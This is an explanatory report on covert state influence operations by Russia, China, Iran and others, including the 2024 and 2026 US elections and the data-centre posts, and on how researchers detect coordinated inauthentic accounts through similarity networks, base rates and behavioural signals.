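The Internet Research Agency invented American commentators, but according to US prosecutors, the Russian state broadcaster RT hired real ones in 2023 and 2024. In September 2024 the Justice Department charged two RT employees with secretly financing a media company in Tennessee. The indictment did not name the company, but its description matched Tenet Media, which published videos by well-known right-wing commentators.

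Prosecutors alleged that the RT employees sent the company nearly $10 million through foreign shell companies and helped direct what it published. A fictitious European banker called "Eduard Grigoriann" was presented as the investor. Bond (2024) reported for NPR that the money went to pro-Trump influencers who posted videos critical of Kamala Harris and of Ukraine, and who say they did not know it came from Russia. Prosecutors treated the influencers as having been deceived and did not charge them, but alleged that the company's founders knew who was paying.

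No court has tested these allegations at a trial of the two employees. If they are correct, the method avoids most of the weaknesses of fake accounts. The commentators used their own names, spoke in their own voices and already had followers. Meta's rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour would not obviously apply, because the deception concerned the source of the money. Investigators had to follow payments and messages instead.

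The effect of the money is much harder to determine. Commentators who already opposed aid to Ukraine would presumably have kept saying so without being paid. The funding may have let them publish more, and it gave RT's employees a chance to suggest subjects. Prosecutors said the videos did not express a uniform view but often suited Russia's interest in widening American divisions. The operation also cost much more than the networks Meta found in 2026, and paying by bank transfer leaves records.

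### The American elections of 2024 and 2026

Several of these campaigns targeted the 2024 presidential election at once. After Joe Biden withdrew, Storm-1516 and Storm-1679 switched their attacks to Kamala Harris, according to Microsoft's *MTAC Election Report 4*. One Storm-1679 video showed a fake New York billboard with false claims about her. Storm-1516 produced fabricated accusations against her running mate, Tim Walz, and a staged video of someone tearing up ballots marked for Trump.

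On election day in 2024, polling places in several US states received hoax bomb threats. The FBI said many appeared to come from Russian email domains, according to NPR's *Foreign influence efforts reached a fever pitch during the 2024 elections* (2024). An email domain is weak evidence on its own, since people outside Russia can use a Russian email service.

American intelligence agencies later reviewed that election. Matishak (2026), in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*, cites several anonymous sources who described the classified findings. Russia had made the largest foreign effort to influence voters, in favour of Trump and against Harris, but the agencies found no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered. This probably refers to interference in the voting process itself, so the finding doesn't establish that Russian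 propaganda had no effect on anyone's vote.

For the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the Russian campaigns mostly used familiar methods. From early September, Matryoshka circulated AI-generated videos in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher seemed to urge Americans not to vote for Democrats. Other Russian operations published fabricated reports of corruption among Democratic candidates and messages about Democrats turning away from Israel.

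Storm-1516's best-documented effort began on 20 October, when a month-old account with few followers posted two videos on X that baselessly accused a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas of sexual assault. The account's profile gave an American location, but X had marked it as possibly using a proxy to hide its location. Fifteen accounts that Linvill identified as bots shared the post immediately. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos themselves. All three had promoted Storm-1516 stories before, and one had advertised for paid partnerships. Other accounts then shared those posts in replies to politicians and journalists.

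One video had about 857,000 views within 24 hours, according to Alethea, a threat intelligence company, and Meduza later reported more than 1.3 million for one post. By late Wednesday X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two large accounts had deleted their posts. The views show how quickly three established accounts can spread a post that few people would otherwise have seen. However, the number of views is not the number of people who watched, and the fake counts on Matryoshka's videos are a reason to be suspicious of any view count on X.

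On 21 October two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, described a new classified assessment to reporters. They said Russia was trying to damage Democrats and confidence in the election, but also opposed Republicans who had supported Ukraine. *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* (Matishak, 2026) also reports that the assessment found no country trying to hack election infrastructure or alter votes. Both men had a partisan interest, and the public cannot read the assessment. But Graphika, Alethea and the Clemson researchers had independently identified Russian operations attacking Democratic candidates.

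Those researchers expected the Russian groups to shift their attention to voting and ballot processing around election day. There were many rumours for them to amplify. In Open Measures' *After the Vote*, Jared Holt describes thousands of accounts spreading reports of power cuts and machine errors as signs of a plot against Republican voters. The rumours came largely from accounts and communities that had made similar claims about earlier elections, so any Russian contribution would be hard to distinguish. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and the rumours faded after Trump said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results, though he later cast doubt on the voting machines.

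An official judgement on Russia's role may take time. The intelligence agencies finished their review of the 2024 election in 2025, but its findings did not reach the press until September 2026. Storm-1516 is already active ahead of the next American campaign. In an interview that Jackson and Hendrix published on 6 December, Linvill said it had launched new stories the week before.

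## What do China, Iran and other states do?

China's operators run enormous numbers of fake accounts, but hardly anyone reads their posts. Iran's networks are much smaller, but some have gained tens of thousands of followers. The US military has also run covert campaigns, and in 2026 Meta removed networks from Israel and Bulgaria that used much the same methods as Russia's contractors.

### Spamouflage

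China's best-known operation is Spamouflage, whose name combines "spam" and "camouflage". Its accounts praise the Chinese government and attack its critics, often amid large amounts of unrelated material. Google's bulletins describe a Chinese network on YouTube that fits this pattern, though they don't use the name. In 2023 the network's channels mostly uploaded spam about music, entertainment and lifestyle, and only a very small subset covered China and US foreign affairs (Google, *TAG Bulletin*, 2023).

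Followers of the Russian Internet Research Agency's accounts enjoyed their harmless posts. Spamouflage's filler may make its accounts look less political, but it gives people little reason to follow them.

Operators open new channels as Google removes the old ones. The monthly removal figures add up to 5,952 channels in Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) and 9,173 in its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026). The six-month total of more than 15,000 is far more than Google linked to any other country.

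Chinese networks also inflate their own engagement figures. DFRLab's *Inauthentic Chinese X accounts amplifying Trump shooting and Biden withdrawal conspiracy theories* (2024) describes ten accounts that wrote posts and 165 automated accounts that spread them. Most of the automated accounts served only one of the ten. Over a year, the automated accounts reposted or quoted the most heavily promoted account 1,938 times, so it could look popular even if no real person read it.

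The best evidence on the audience for these operations comes from six networks, three Chinese and three Iranian, that Twitter removed before the 2022 American midterms. Renée DiResta helped to analyse them at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online manipulation. She writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that the networks produced 705,864 tweets in total, of which 592,333 (84%) got no likes.

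The operators may carry on because their managers count posts rather than readers. But some of the work is aimed at one person, so it doesn't need a large audience.

### Police officers and "cyber special operations"

In August 2023 Meta attributed Spamouflage to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. Much more detail about such work emerged in February 2026, because a user OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on it. The reports covered "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert campaigns against the Chinese government's critics at home and abroad. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) compares the reports with what investigators could find online.

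One report claimed that 300 operators worked in the user's province alone, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. Together, the reports mentioned thousands of accounts, more than 300 foreign platforms and over 100 tactics. People writing to their superiors have reasons to exaggerate. OpenAI could not check every claim, but several of the more specific ones matched real activity.

For example, the user described an attempt to harass the dissident Jie Lijian by announcing that he had died. Fake obituaries and pictures of gravestones had indeed spread online in August 2023. Another target was Hui Bo, a government critic who posts on X. The user said operators had insulted him until he argued back, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. The user also claimed that operators had opened dozens of accounts that looked like his. When OpenAI checked in November 2025, X had restricted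 Hui's account, and a search for his name brought up impostor accounts instead of his. OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints had caused the restriction.

On Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, investigators found five more fake Hui Bo accounts, all created on 5 December 2024. According to the user, the aim was to get onto Bluesky before the dissidents did. Some tactics in the reports went beyond social media. Operators supposedly posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law, and forged US county court documents, hoping a platform would take something down.

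Likes and shares are a poor measure of attempts to intimidate critics. A message that frightens one dissident into silence would score very low on the Breakout Scale. In reports, the user claimed that some targets had lost followers, posted less or given up entirely. OpenAI could not verify most of this, and several of the named targets were still posting in late November 2025. But police can also visit a critic's relatives in China, which makes the threat easier to take seriously.

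#### The campaign against Japan's prime minister

The same user's attempt to influence a foreign public went badly. In October 2025 they asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister and had criticised the human rights situation in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The plan included negative comments about her, emails from invented foreign residents complaining about her position on immigration, and posts stirring up anger over American tariffs to distract from relations with China.

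ChatGPT refused to help with the campaign. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The report included a hashtag calling Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont", which OpenAI found on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists. The campaign's most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and none of its YouTube videos had more than four. The user said that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

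The user's wider figures show little more engagement. Their unit reported making more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of those, or about 0.3%, drew more than 300 shares or comments.

#### Private contractors

Like Russia, China uses private companies. Google's *TAG Bulletin* (2025) reports that the company blocked 25 web domains from its news services because they were linked to a Chinese campaign involving Shanghai Haixun Technology. Another private Chinese firm was probably responsible for the posts that caused an argument in the United States in 2026.

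### The data-centre posts

In January 2026, accounts on X began posting about the "capacity auctions" of PJM, an American electricity grid operator. In these auctions, PJM pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. The auction price, which consumers ultimately pay, had reached its legal maximum. The accounts linked to real local news stories and added AI-generated cartoons in which the owners of data centres got rich while families opened their electricity bills.

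#### What OpenAI found

In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) traced some of this material to a group of banned ChatGPT accounts that it called "Data Center Bandwagon". The users wrote their instructions in Simplified Chinese, asked for comments in English and posed as Americans from various backgrounds. OpenAI thinks they worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

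The users also asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a dissident known online as "Teacher Li", but it refused to write them. Posing as Chinese immigrants in America, they wrote messages urging a YouTuber to get a former Chinese police officer to talk about the failures of US policy. A work report they uploaded described how to build believable Facebook personas, starting with posts about daily life and keeping backup accounts ready. This plan was far more careful than the posts investigators found.

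A separate group of accounts, which OpenAI called "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons criticising American trade and technology policy, with instructions to show Donald Trump but never China or its leader, Xi Jinping. One user called the social media accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a discussion. The users' vocabulary suggested ties to China's public security system, but OpenAI could not identify their employer. Related accounts on X falsely claimed that someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data.

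Spamouflage accounts had already attacked companies in 2022, when they criticised Lynas, Appia and USA Rare Earth, three mining companies whose projects threatened China's dominance in rare earths. OpenAI sees the same motive here, since Beijing has made AI a national priority. This is plausible, but the inference rests mostly on timing and choice of target, and it concerns OpenAI's own reputation.

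#### What X announced, and what a researcher found

On 27 August, X announced that it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them, or 0.1%, were posting in a way that the company said "could manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy" (Axios, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, 2026). X did not say how many people had seen the posts or what the other accounts had been doing.

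Darren Linvill, the Clemson University researcher who also tracks Storm-1516, checked X's claim that Chinese bots fuelled the backlash against data centres. He searched his team's archive, which keeps data from accounts that X has suspended, for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. The search returned 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 of the accounts had received no engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he said, in remarks reported by Business Insider and repeated in The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*.

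Linvill's count is a minimum, because a search for one hashtag misses posts that didn't use it. Some of the posts X displayed had already appeared in OpenAI's June report, and he considers the two cases clearly connected. X's August announcement apparently covered part of a campaign that lasted a few days in January and that OpenAI had already exposed. The announcement got 3.2 million views, far more than the posts themselves.

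#### Blaming China for local opposition

By then some politicians and investors were already blaming foreigners for Americans' opposition to data centres. In May Doug Burgum, the Interior Secretary, said some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money". Kevin O'Leary, a television personality investing in a huge data centre in Utah, accused two local organisations of working for the Chinese government and claimed there was evidence of millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. Both organisations denied any connection with China. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), a report by NPR, examined the tax records of one of them, Alliance for a Better Utah, which had taken in about $200,000 in 2024, roughly what it had raised each year for a decade.

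Opposition to data centres was real and growing. In a University of Pennsylvania survey in early August, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 12 points more than in February and March. The increase came after the January posts had stopped. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, restricted construction that month and said he was responding to his constituents, not to anything from China.

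DiResta warns against using the Chinese accounts to dismiss these people. "Evidence of effort is not evidence of impact," she writes, and she compares the mistake to the way some on the left blamed "Russian bots" after 2016. Samuel Woolley, a propaganda researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, says every report he has seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a technology company with an interest in building them. OpenAI needs data centres, and so do the companies of Elon Musk, who owns X.

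That interest doesn't make the findings false. Linvill confirmed that the accounts existed, and OpenAI itself reported that they had little effect. Linvill told NPR that he couldn't rule out secret Chinese payments to influencers, though he had found little sign of a coordinated effort. He thinks China usually cares more about what Americans think of China than about what they think of their neighbours. If so, the capacity-auction posts were an unusual experiment, or perhaps a contractor wrote them just to fill its quota.

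### Iran

Iranian operators put more work into each account. In the first half of 2026 Meta removed three networks that it traced to people in Iran.

| Main targets | Assets Meta removed | Followers | Who the operators claimed to be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 4 Facebook accounts, 31 Instagram accounts | 79,400 on Instagram | Activists, students and graphic designers in American cities |
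| Azerbaijan | 15 Facebook accounts, 7 Pages, 96 Instagram accounts | 23,600 on Facebook, 77,200 on Instagram | Local news outlets |
| Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia and Sudan | 23 Facebook accounts, 13 Pages, 1 Group, 11 Instagram accounts | 12,800 on Facebook Pages, 4,200 on Instagram | Researchers, nurses and women's rights advocates |

The network aimed at the United States had only 35 accounts. Its operators ran political meme accounts and connected only through American and Canadian internet addresses. They tagged real journalists and politicians in their posts and proposed working with them. The posts attacked Republicans and discussed immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

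These methods are closer to the Internet Research Agency's than to Spamouflage's, and they worked better. The network had more than twice the combined following of the three Russian networks tied to the Social Design Agency or ANO Dialog. Meta does not say how many of the followers were American or how many people saw the posts.

Azerbaijanis living in Iran ran the network aimed at Azerbaijan, which helps explain how it could pass for local media. They created a separate brand for each subject, such as religion or criticism of the European Union, and avoided openly praising Iran. Each brand had its own operators and devices, presumably so that discovering one wouldn't expose the rest. The operators also kept spare accounts.

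In Africa, the operators took pictures of local people, added activist symbols and used the edited pictures as profile photographs. They posted in real activists' Facebook groups, supporting Hamas and arguing against diplomatic relations between African countries and Israel.

Iran's aims are fairly consistent across these cases. Its operators attack Israel, the United States and nearby governments that Tehran distrusts, usually by taking up a cause that local people already support. Google's 2026 bulletins show the same themes in languages including Swahili, Pashto and Spanish. In 2022 some Iranian accounts used Reddit to endorse left-wing candidates for minor American offices, and DiResta reports that one of Iran's networks got some attention there.

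### Democracies and firms based in them

In July and August 2022 Twitter and Meta removed covert accounts that promoted American interests in Central Asia, Afghanistan, Iran and the Arabic-speaking Middle East. The companies gave the data to Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, and their report *Unheard Voice* (2022) describes almost five years of activity. The operators used computer-generated faces for invented people and ran sham news outlets with names such as *Vostochnaya Pravda*. Some Facebook Pages had probably bought followers. Many accounts posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute, a sign of automation.

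The results were as poor as China's. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. One of the few videos to reach hundreds of thousands of people was a non-political one about an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert. The two accounts with the most followers in Twitter's data openly declared a connection to the US military.

Neither company named an organisation at first. Meta later linked its part of the network to individuals associated with the US military, and DiResta writes that her group at Stanford investigated covert operations by contractors linked to the Pentagon. In *The Case Against Covert Western Propaganda*, Uren (2022) argued that liberal democracies should not run such campaigns. The engagement figures support a practical version of his argument, since secrecy in this case added risk without attracting more readers.

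Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) found that the US military had run a campaign in the Philippines that used fake Filipino accounts to attack Chinese medical aid, including face masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine. Reuters identified at least 300 such accounts on X. The campaign began in 2020 under Donald Trump and continued into mid-2021 under Joe Biden.

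The campaign was meant to reduce China's influence, but the people who might act on the posts were Filipinos deciding whether to be vaccinated. One of the Reuters reporters told Democracy Now! that nobody could measure the effect. He called distrust of Sinovac "incredibly harmful" because for a time no other vaccine was available in the Philippines.

Private operators in democracies do similar work. The Israeli influence-for-hire network that used "Mother-Child" accounts was one of the largest in Meta's 2026 report, with 215 Facebook and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Before France's municipal elections, its operators created brands to criticise candidates and warn of "Islamization". They also posted anti-Muslim and anti-immigrant material in Britain and Australia, wrote about party politics in Togo and Gabon, and attacked the governments of Iran and Angola. A small group of bots commented on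 New York's mayoral campaign. Meta didn't name the clients, and nothing in its report shows that the Israeli government was one of them.

A network that supported Ukraine had far less success. Meta traced it to a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria and removed its 72 Facebook accounts and 16 Instagram accounts. The network had about 500 followers on Instagram. Its operator or operators had built imitation local news sites for ten countries, filled them with AI-written articles under invented bylines, and used fake accounts to spread the links. The articles called for support for Ukraine's military and tried to damage politicians considered friendly to Russia. The methods closely resembled those of the Russian networks that posed as local media in Hungary. Meta again reported no link to a government.

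### Which operations go uncounted?

Much of the public evidence about influence operations comes from American technology companies, Western governments and the researchers who work with them. *Unheard Voice* acknowledges that the field has overwhelmingly studied authoritarian countries such as Russia, China and Iran. Campaigns by Western governments are therefore probably undercounted. A European agency set up to find interference against Europe has little reason to look for fake accounts that a European government runs in Africa, and American intelligence agencies won't publish a list of the fake accounts the Pentagon runs.

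There is also little reporting on platforms that don't publish takedowns. When Meta and Twitter removed the pro-American accounts in 2022, related ones stayed active on Telegram and on the Russian networks VKontakte and Odnoklassniki. The Chinese police user described tens of thousands of posts on foreign platforms but millions on Chinese ones, where outside investigators see much less.

Even when a company reports, the ranking of countries depends on what it counts. China is a distant third in Meta's record because Meta counts a network of thousands of accounts once. Google removed far more YouTube channels linked to China than to any other country in 2026. Google also names no country for about half of the campaigns it ended in May 2026.

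Google's bulletins include many countries that seldom make international news for influence operations. In the first half of 2026 it removed Pakistani channels that criticised India, Cambodian channels that criticised Thailand, and channels from Argentina and Chile that took sides in Colombia's presidential election. A group of 45 channels linked to Denmark supported the European Union and criticised Russia and the United States. Another 148 channels, linked to Bangladesh, posted in French to promote a politician in Benin. Google describes each case in a sentence or two and doesn't say whether a government, a company or a few individuals ran the channels.

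## How are covert networks found?

Investigators look for accounts that behave more alike than chance would explain. A single fake account can pass for a real person, but fifty accounts that share the same obscure links in the same week are harder to explain as coincidence. Researchers map these similarities as a coordination network, a graph in which each point is an account and each line joins two accounts that behave suspiciously alike.

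### From bots to groups

Early detection tools mostly checked accounts one at a time. Researchers trained a program to tell human users from bots, which are accounts run by software, using examples of each. Such a program is unlikely to detect an operation like the Internet Research Agency, whose staff wrote their posts themselves.

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) proposed looking for groups of accounts instead. A single account changing its username is unremarkable, but the researchers found 23 accounts that took the same username within five days. Another six accounts passed seven names among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, apparently to collect money from both sides. The researchers could check three of their five case studies with a bot detector, and in two of those, most of the coordinated accounts received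 human-like scores.

### Building a coordination network

The standard method has five steps:

1. Choose a kind of item that accounts can share, such as links, hashtags, images or reposts. List what each account shared, and leave out accounts that posted too little to judge.
2. Give rare items more weight than popular ones.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Keep only the pairs whose similarity is above a threshold.
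5. Read the posts of the clusters that remain.

The usual measure for the third step is cosine similarity, which is 0 for two accounts with nothing in common and 1 for two that shared the same items in the same proportions. If every link counts equally and nobody shares a link twice, the formula is:

similarity = links both accounts shared ÷ √(links the first shared × links the second shared)

Suppose three accounts each share five links.

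| Account | Links shared |
| --- | --- |
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| C | 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 |

A and B have four links in common, so their similarity is 4 ÷ √(5 × 5) = 0.8. A and C have only link 5 in common, which gives 0.2. B and C have none, which gives 0. A threshold of 0.5 therefore connects A with B and leaves C on its own.

Weighting can reverse this result. A common formula sets an item's weight at ln(1 + N ÷ n), where N is the number of accounts in the data and n is the number that shared the item. Among 10,000 accounts, a link that half of them shared has a weight of about 1.1, and a link that only ten shared has a weight of about 6.9. If links 1 to 4 are popular and links 5 and 6 are rare, the similarity of A and B falls from 0.8 to about 0.09, because all they have in common is big news stories. If links 1 to 4 are rare and the other two are popular, the similarity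 rises to 0.99.

Pacheco and colleagues applied the method to tweets about the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation that Russian disinformation had targeted. They compared which tweets each account had retweeted and kept only the 0.5% of connections between the most similar accounts. Two of the groups that emerged promoted opposing messages, one for the White Helmets and the other against them.

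The method also works on video platforms, with some changes. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (Luceri, Salkar and colleagues, 2025) examined 793,000 TikTok videos about the 2024 American election. Most of the traditional signals still exposed coordinated accounts, some of which used AI-generated voiceovers to copy content. Comparing video transcripts did not help, and neither did looking at Duets and Stitches, two features for building a new video on someone else's.

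### Choosing the threshold

Researchers have not agreed on how similar two accounts must be to count as coordinated. The survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) lists studies that use different similarity measures, filters and ways of grouping accounts. Using a single threshold for every pair of accounts is also statistically flawed, because very active accounts share so many popular items that they look alike by chance.

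*A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) uses accounts from a Cuban operation to show how a fixed similarity threshold can mislead. Two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74 in the hashtags they used, so a threshold of 0.7 would have flagged both. The researchers then simulated equally active accounts that picked hashtags at random, in proportion to each hashtag's popularity. Fewer than 1% of the simulations gave a similarity that high for the less active pair, but more than 90% did for the more active pair. Only the less active pair's similarity was unlikely to arise by chance.

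They then combined the evidence from hashtags, links and retweets, and tested the method on nine operations that Twitter had identified. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen operation account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best version averaged about 0.75, but scores ranged from nearly 1.0 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, where ordinary users looked more coordinated than the operators did.

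Even these scores cover only accounts active enough to compare. In one Chinese operation, 124 of 699 accounts met that condition, so the method could not assess the other 82%.

### Fans and activists coordinate too

Fans who agree to post one hashtag on an album's release day will form a dense cluster in a coordination network, as will campaigners who paste a charity's suggested message. On one day before the 2018 American midterms, the largest cluster that Pacheco and colleagues found had 404 accounts, all of which had posted through "Backfire Trump", an app that tweeted at President Trump whenever gun violence killed someone.

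People can also act in similar ways at the same time without any agreement, such as when a meme or news story spreads. For this reason, in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish coordinated behaviour, which outsiders can measure from public posts, from coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB). They could not tell from their data on the 2019 British election whether the coordinated accounts were authentic.

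The results can be mixed. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (Elmas, Silva and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.5 million tweets from the early months of the war and kept only the most similar 0.001% of account pairs, which left 11 groups with about 540 accounts in total. The largest group mostly retweeted accounts associated with Iran's Supreme Leader. Another promoted the press office and publications of the Ahmadiyya, a Muslim community, and a third asked for Starlink internet access for Gaza.

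One group of accounts pasted a call for a ceasefire written by the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying organisation that ran the campaign openly on its own website. The researchers could not tell from the tweets whether this was ordinary lobbying or whether someone had used a network of bots to help. They thought bots might be involved because the accounts had written almost nothing else and retweeted heavily.

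They also checked the 191 posts that each group had retweeted most for misleading claims and found 12 that contained them, all in three of the groups. The true number may be higher, because a researcher checked only the posts that an AI model had flagged. The count also left out a fourth group that had pasted one of the same claims instead of retweeting it. Still, most of the groups seem to have been engaged in advocacy or religious solidarity, so a platform that removed every coordinated group would have silenced many people for campaigning together. Toxic language was not a reliable sign of misleading claims either. The group with the most toxic language had none of the 12 misleading posts, and a group with five of them used less toxic language than ordinary users.

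### The base-rate problem

Covert accounts are rare, and this makes even a very good detector unreliable. Imagine a platform with a million accounts, 1,000 of them covert. A detector catches 99% of the covert accounts and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. It finds 990 covert accounts, but it also flags 9,990 innocent ones:

share of flags that are correct = 990 ÷ (990 + 9,990) ≈ 9%

Ten out of eleven people the detector flags have done nothing wrong. For nine out of ten flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one in 9,000 ordinary accounts.

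To avoid mistaking coincidence for coordination, researchers set strict thresholds and then read the posts themselves. Pacheco and colleagues chose settings that avoid false accusations, even though those settings miss some coordinated accounts. Looking for groups also helps, because forty accounts are much less likely than two to match by coincidence.

### Recognising operators by their habits

Some researchers have gone back to judging single accounts, but by what they do instead of what they write. In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) studied 12,064 Reddit users active between 2015 and 2018, including 99 whom Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency. They turned each user's history into a sequence of choices, such as starting a discussion, commenting on one, replying to another commenter or waiting. They then trained a program to infer how each user tended to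 choose, given what had just happened, and to separate the agency's accounts from the rest.

The agency's accounts posted again within a minute 25.2% of the time, compared with 12.8% for ordinary users, and were more likely to go more than three days without posting. Many started discussions or commented on them but seldom replied to anyone, which fits a workforce with posting quotas.

The best version of the program, which used accounts' habits, scored 94.9% on macro-F1, and a program that compared the text of posts scored 91.2%. Macro-F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of targets found, averaged across the agency's accounts and ordinary users, so 94.9% is not the share of operators caught. When the programs were given only an account's first three actions, the gap was much wider, with the habit-based program scoring 91.4% and the text-based one 74.2%. This suggests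 that a platform could spot some operators before they gain an audience.

These scores are impressive, but they come from a single operation that ended years ago. Reddit had named 944 accounts, but most had no visible activity left, and only 99 had enough to analyse. The data contained about one agency account for every 120 ordinary users. Covert accounts would probably be rarer on a real platform, so a larger share of the flags would be wrong. The program consistently classified three of the agency's accounts as ordinary users, and the researchers found no clear sign of propaganda in those accounts' posts. Reddit may have misidentified them, or it may have had evidence that the public cannot see. Schneider and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases to a human analyst instead of acting on them automatically.

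### Chinese-language spam on Japanese X

In the largest of these studies, *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) found hardly any political content. They collected every post that X had labelled as Japanese between May 2024 and March 2026. Among these posts, they found more than a million accounts that wrote mainly in Chinese, which they identified by the near absence of kana, the phonetic characters used in Japanese but not in Chinese.

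The researchers then removed emoji, links, spaces and invisible characters from the posts and searched for repeated wording. Before this cleaning, only 2,327 of the 65.6 million posts with the most common message had matched exactly. They counted a text as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one had posted it more than three times. They counted an account as coordinated if such texts made up at least half of its posts.

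The rule classified 734,173 accounts as coordinated, or 68.9% of the Chinese-language accounts. These accounts had about 495 million posts, and half of them were active for less than two days. When the researchers applied the same rule to Japanese-language accounts for one month, it classified 10.7% of them as coordinated, compared with 63.0% of the Chinese-language ones.

By the time the researchers checked, X had suspended 96.79% of the coordinated accounts, compared with 22.0% of a sample of the other Chinese-language accounts. The difference suggests that the method found accounts that X also considered abusive. But 96.79% is not an accuracy rate, because X doesn't publish its reasons for suspending an account, and its own filters may detect the same kind of repetition. The figure also doesn't account for coordinated accounts that the method missed.

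Most of the posts were offers of easy money, good wishes, small talk or strings of words with no recognisable message. Political claims made up 0.038% of the posts. An AI model sorted the posts into categories. Human coders often disagreed with it, but using their labels would have lowered the political share only to 0.035%.

Activity from the coordinated accounts on X jumped on 13 November 2024, two days after a driver killed 35 people in the Chinese city of Zhuhai. The researchers tentatively attribute the jump to X's payments to users rather than an attempt to distract from the attack. X had begun paying users according to engagement on 8 November, and far more posts mentioned the payments than used words connected with the attack, which appeared in only 3 of about 207,500 written posts. The researchers are cautious because ordinary Chinese-language accounts became more active on the same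 day, and a change in how X labelled posts could have affected both groups.

The study doesn't show that Chinese influence operations in Japan are negligible. It left out accounts that wrote mainly in Japanese, which an operation aimed at Japanese voters would presumably use, and 0.038% of 495 million posts is still about 188,000. More generally, a search for coordination on a large platform will mostly turn up people trying to make money, and investigators have to find the political operations among them.

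### What AI-written text changes

The method used in the Japanese study could detect only repeated wording. Ichikawa and colleagues acknowledge that it would miss accounts that used a large language model (LLM) to word the same message differently every time.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not solve this. Many ordinary people use chatbots to translate or polish their posts, so the detector would flag them too and make the base-rate problem worse. It would also miss propaganda that people write themselves.

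Other signals don't depend on wording. In 2020, Pacheco and colleagues expected operators to use language models to paraphrase their messages, but noted that the paraphrases would probably still carry the same hashtags. An operation has to promote something, so its accounts tend to converge on the same links, people or moments. Di Marco and colleagues cite evidence that even simulated campaigns run by AI agents develop coordination patterns like those of real ones. AI companies can sometimes see evidence that isn't in the posts themselves. OpenAI linked the posts about American data centres to users who had written their instructions in Simplified Chinese.

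### Signals that only platforms hold

Researchers outside the companies work from public posts. A platform can also see the internet address and device behind each account, where the person logged in, and who paid for an advertisement. Meta had the login records, so it could report that the Iranian network aimed at the United States connected only through American and Canadian addresses. Such evidence can connect accounts that never post the same link or phrase, and it helps establish who runs them.

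Twitter's public data once named the app that had sent each tweet. Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, compared the apps used by 43 operations that Twitter removed between 2018 and 2021. They found 48 apps whose names all began with "erased" followed by a number, in 12 apparently unrelated campaigns. The most likely explanation is that several clients rented the same posting service, but the apps no longer exist, so nobody can check.

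In another case, activity on four apps that the Internet Research Agency used rose and fell at the same hours. The apps retweeted real newspapers alongside invented local ones such as @TodayPittsburgh. Across 26 operations, adding information about apps raised the median AUC from 0.56 to 0.64. The gain was modest and the starting point low, but AUC improved in all but one operation. X has since removed the app information from its data.

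### Researchers' access to data

X has also made its data much harder to get. In 2023 it ended free academic access to its API, the interface through which researchers' software collected posts. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Boutopoulou was the lead author of a British taskforce's report on data access, which concluded that researchers still face significant barriers, according to *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026).

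Twitter also used to publish archives of the operations it removed, but X no longer offers them. Silva, Pote, Di Marco and their colleagues tested their methods on these old archives. Outsiders therefore know fairly well how their tools perform against operations from several years ago, but much less about how they perform against current ones. The archives also contain only the operations Twitter caught, so a method that scores well on them may simply be good at finding the kinds of network Twitter found.

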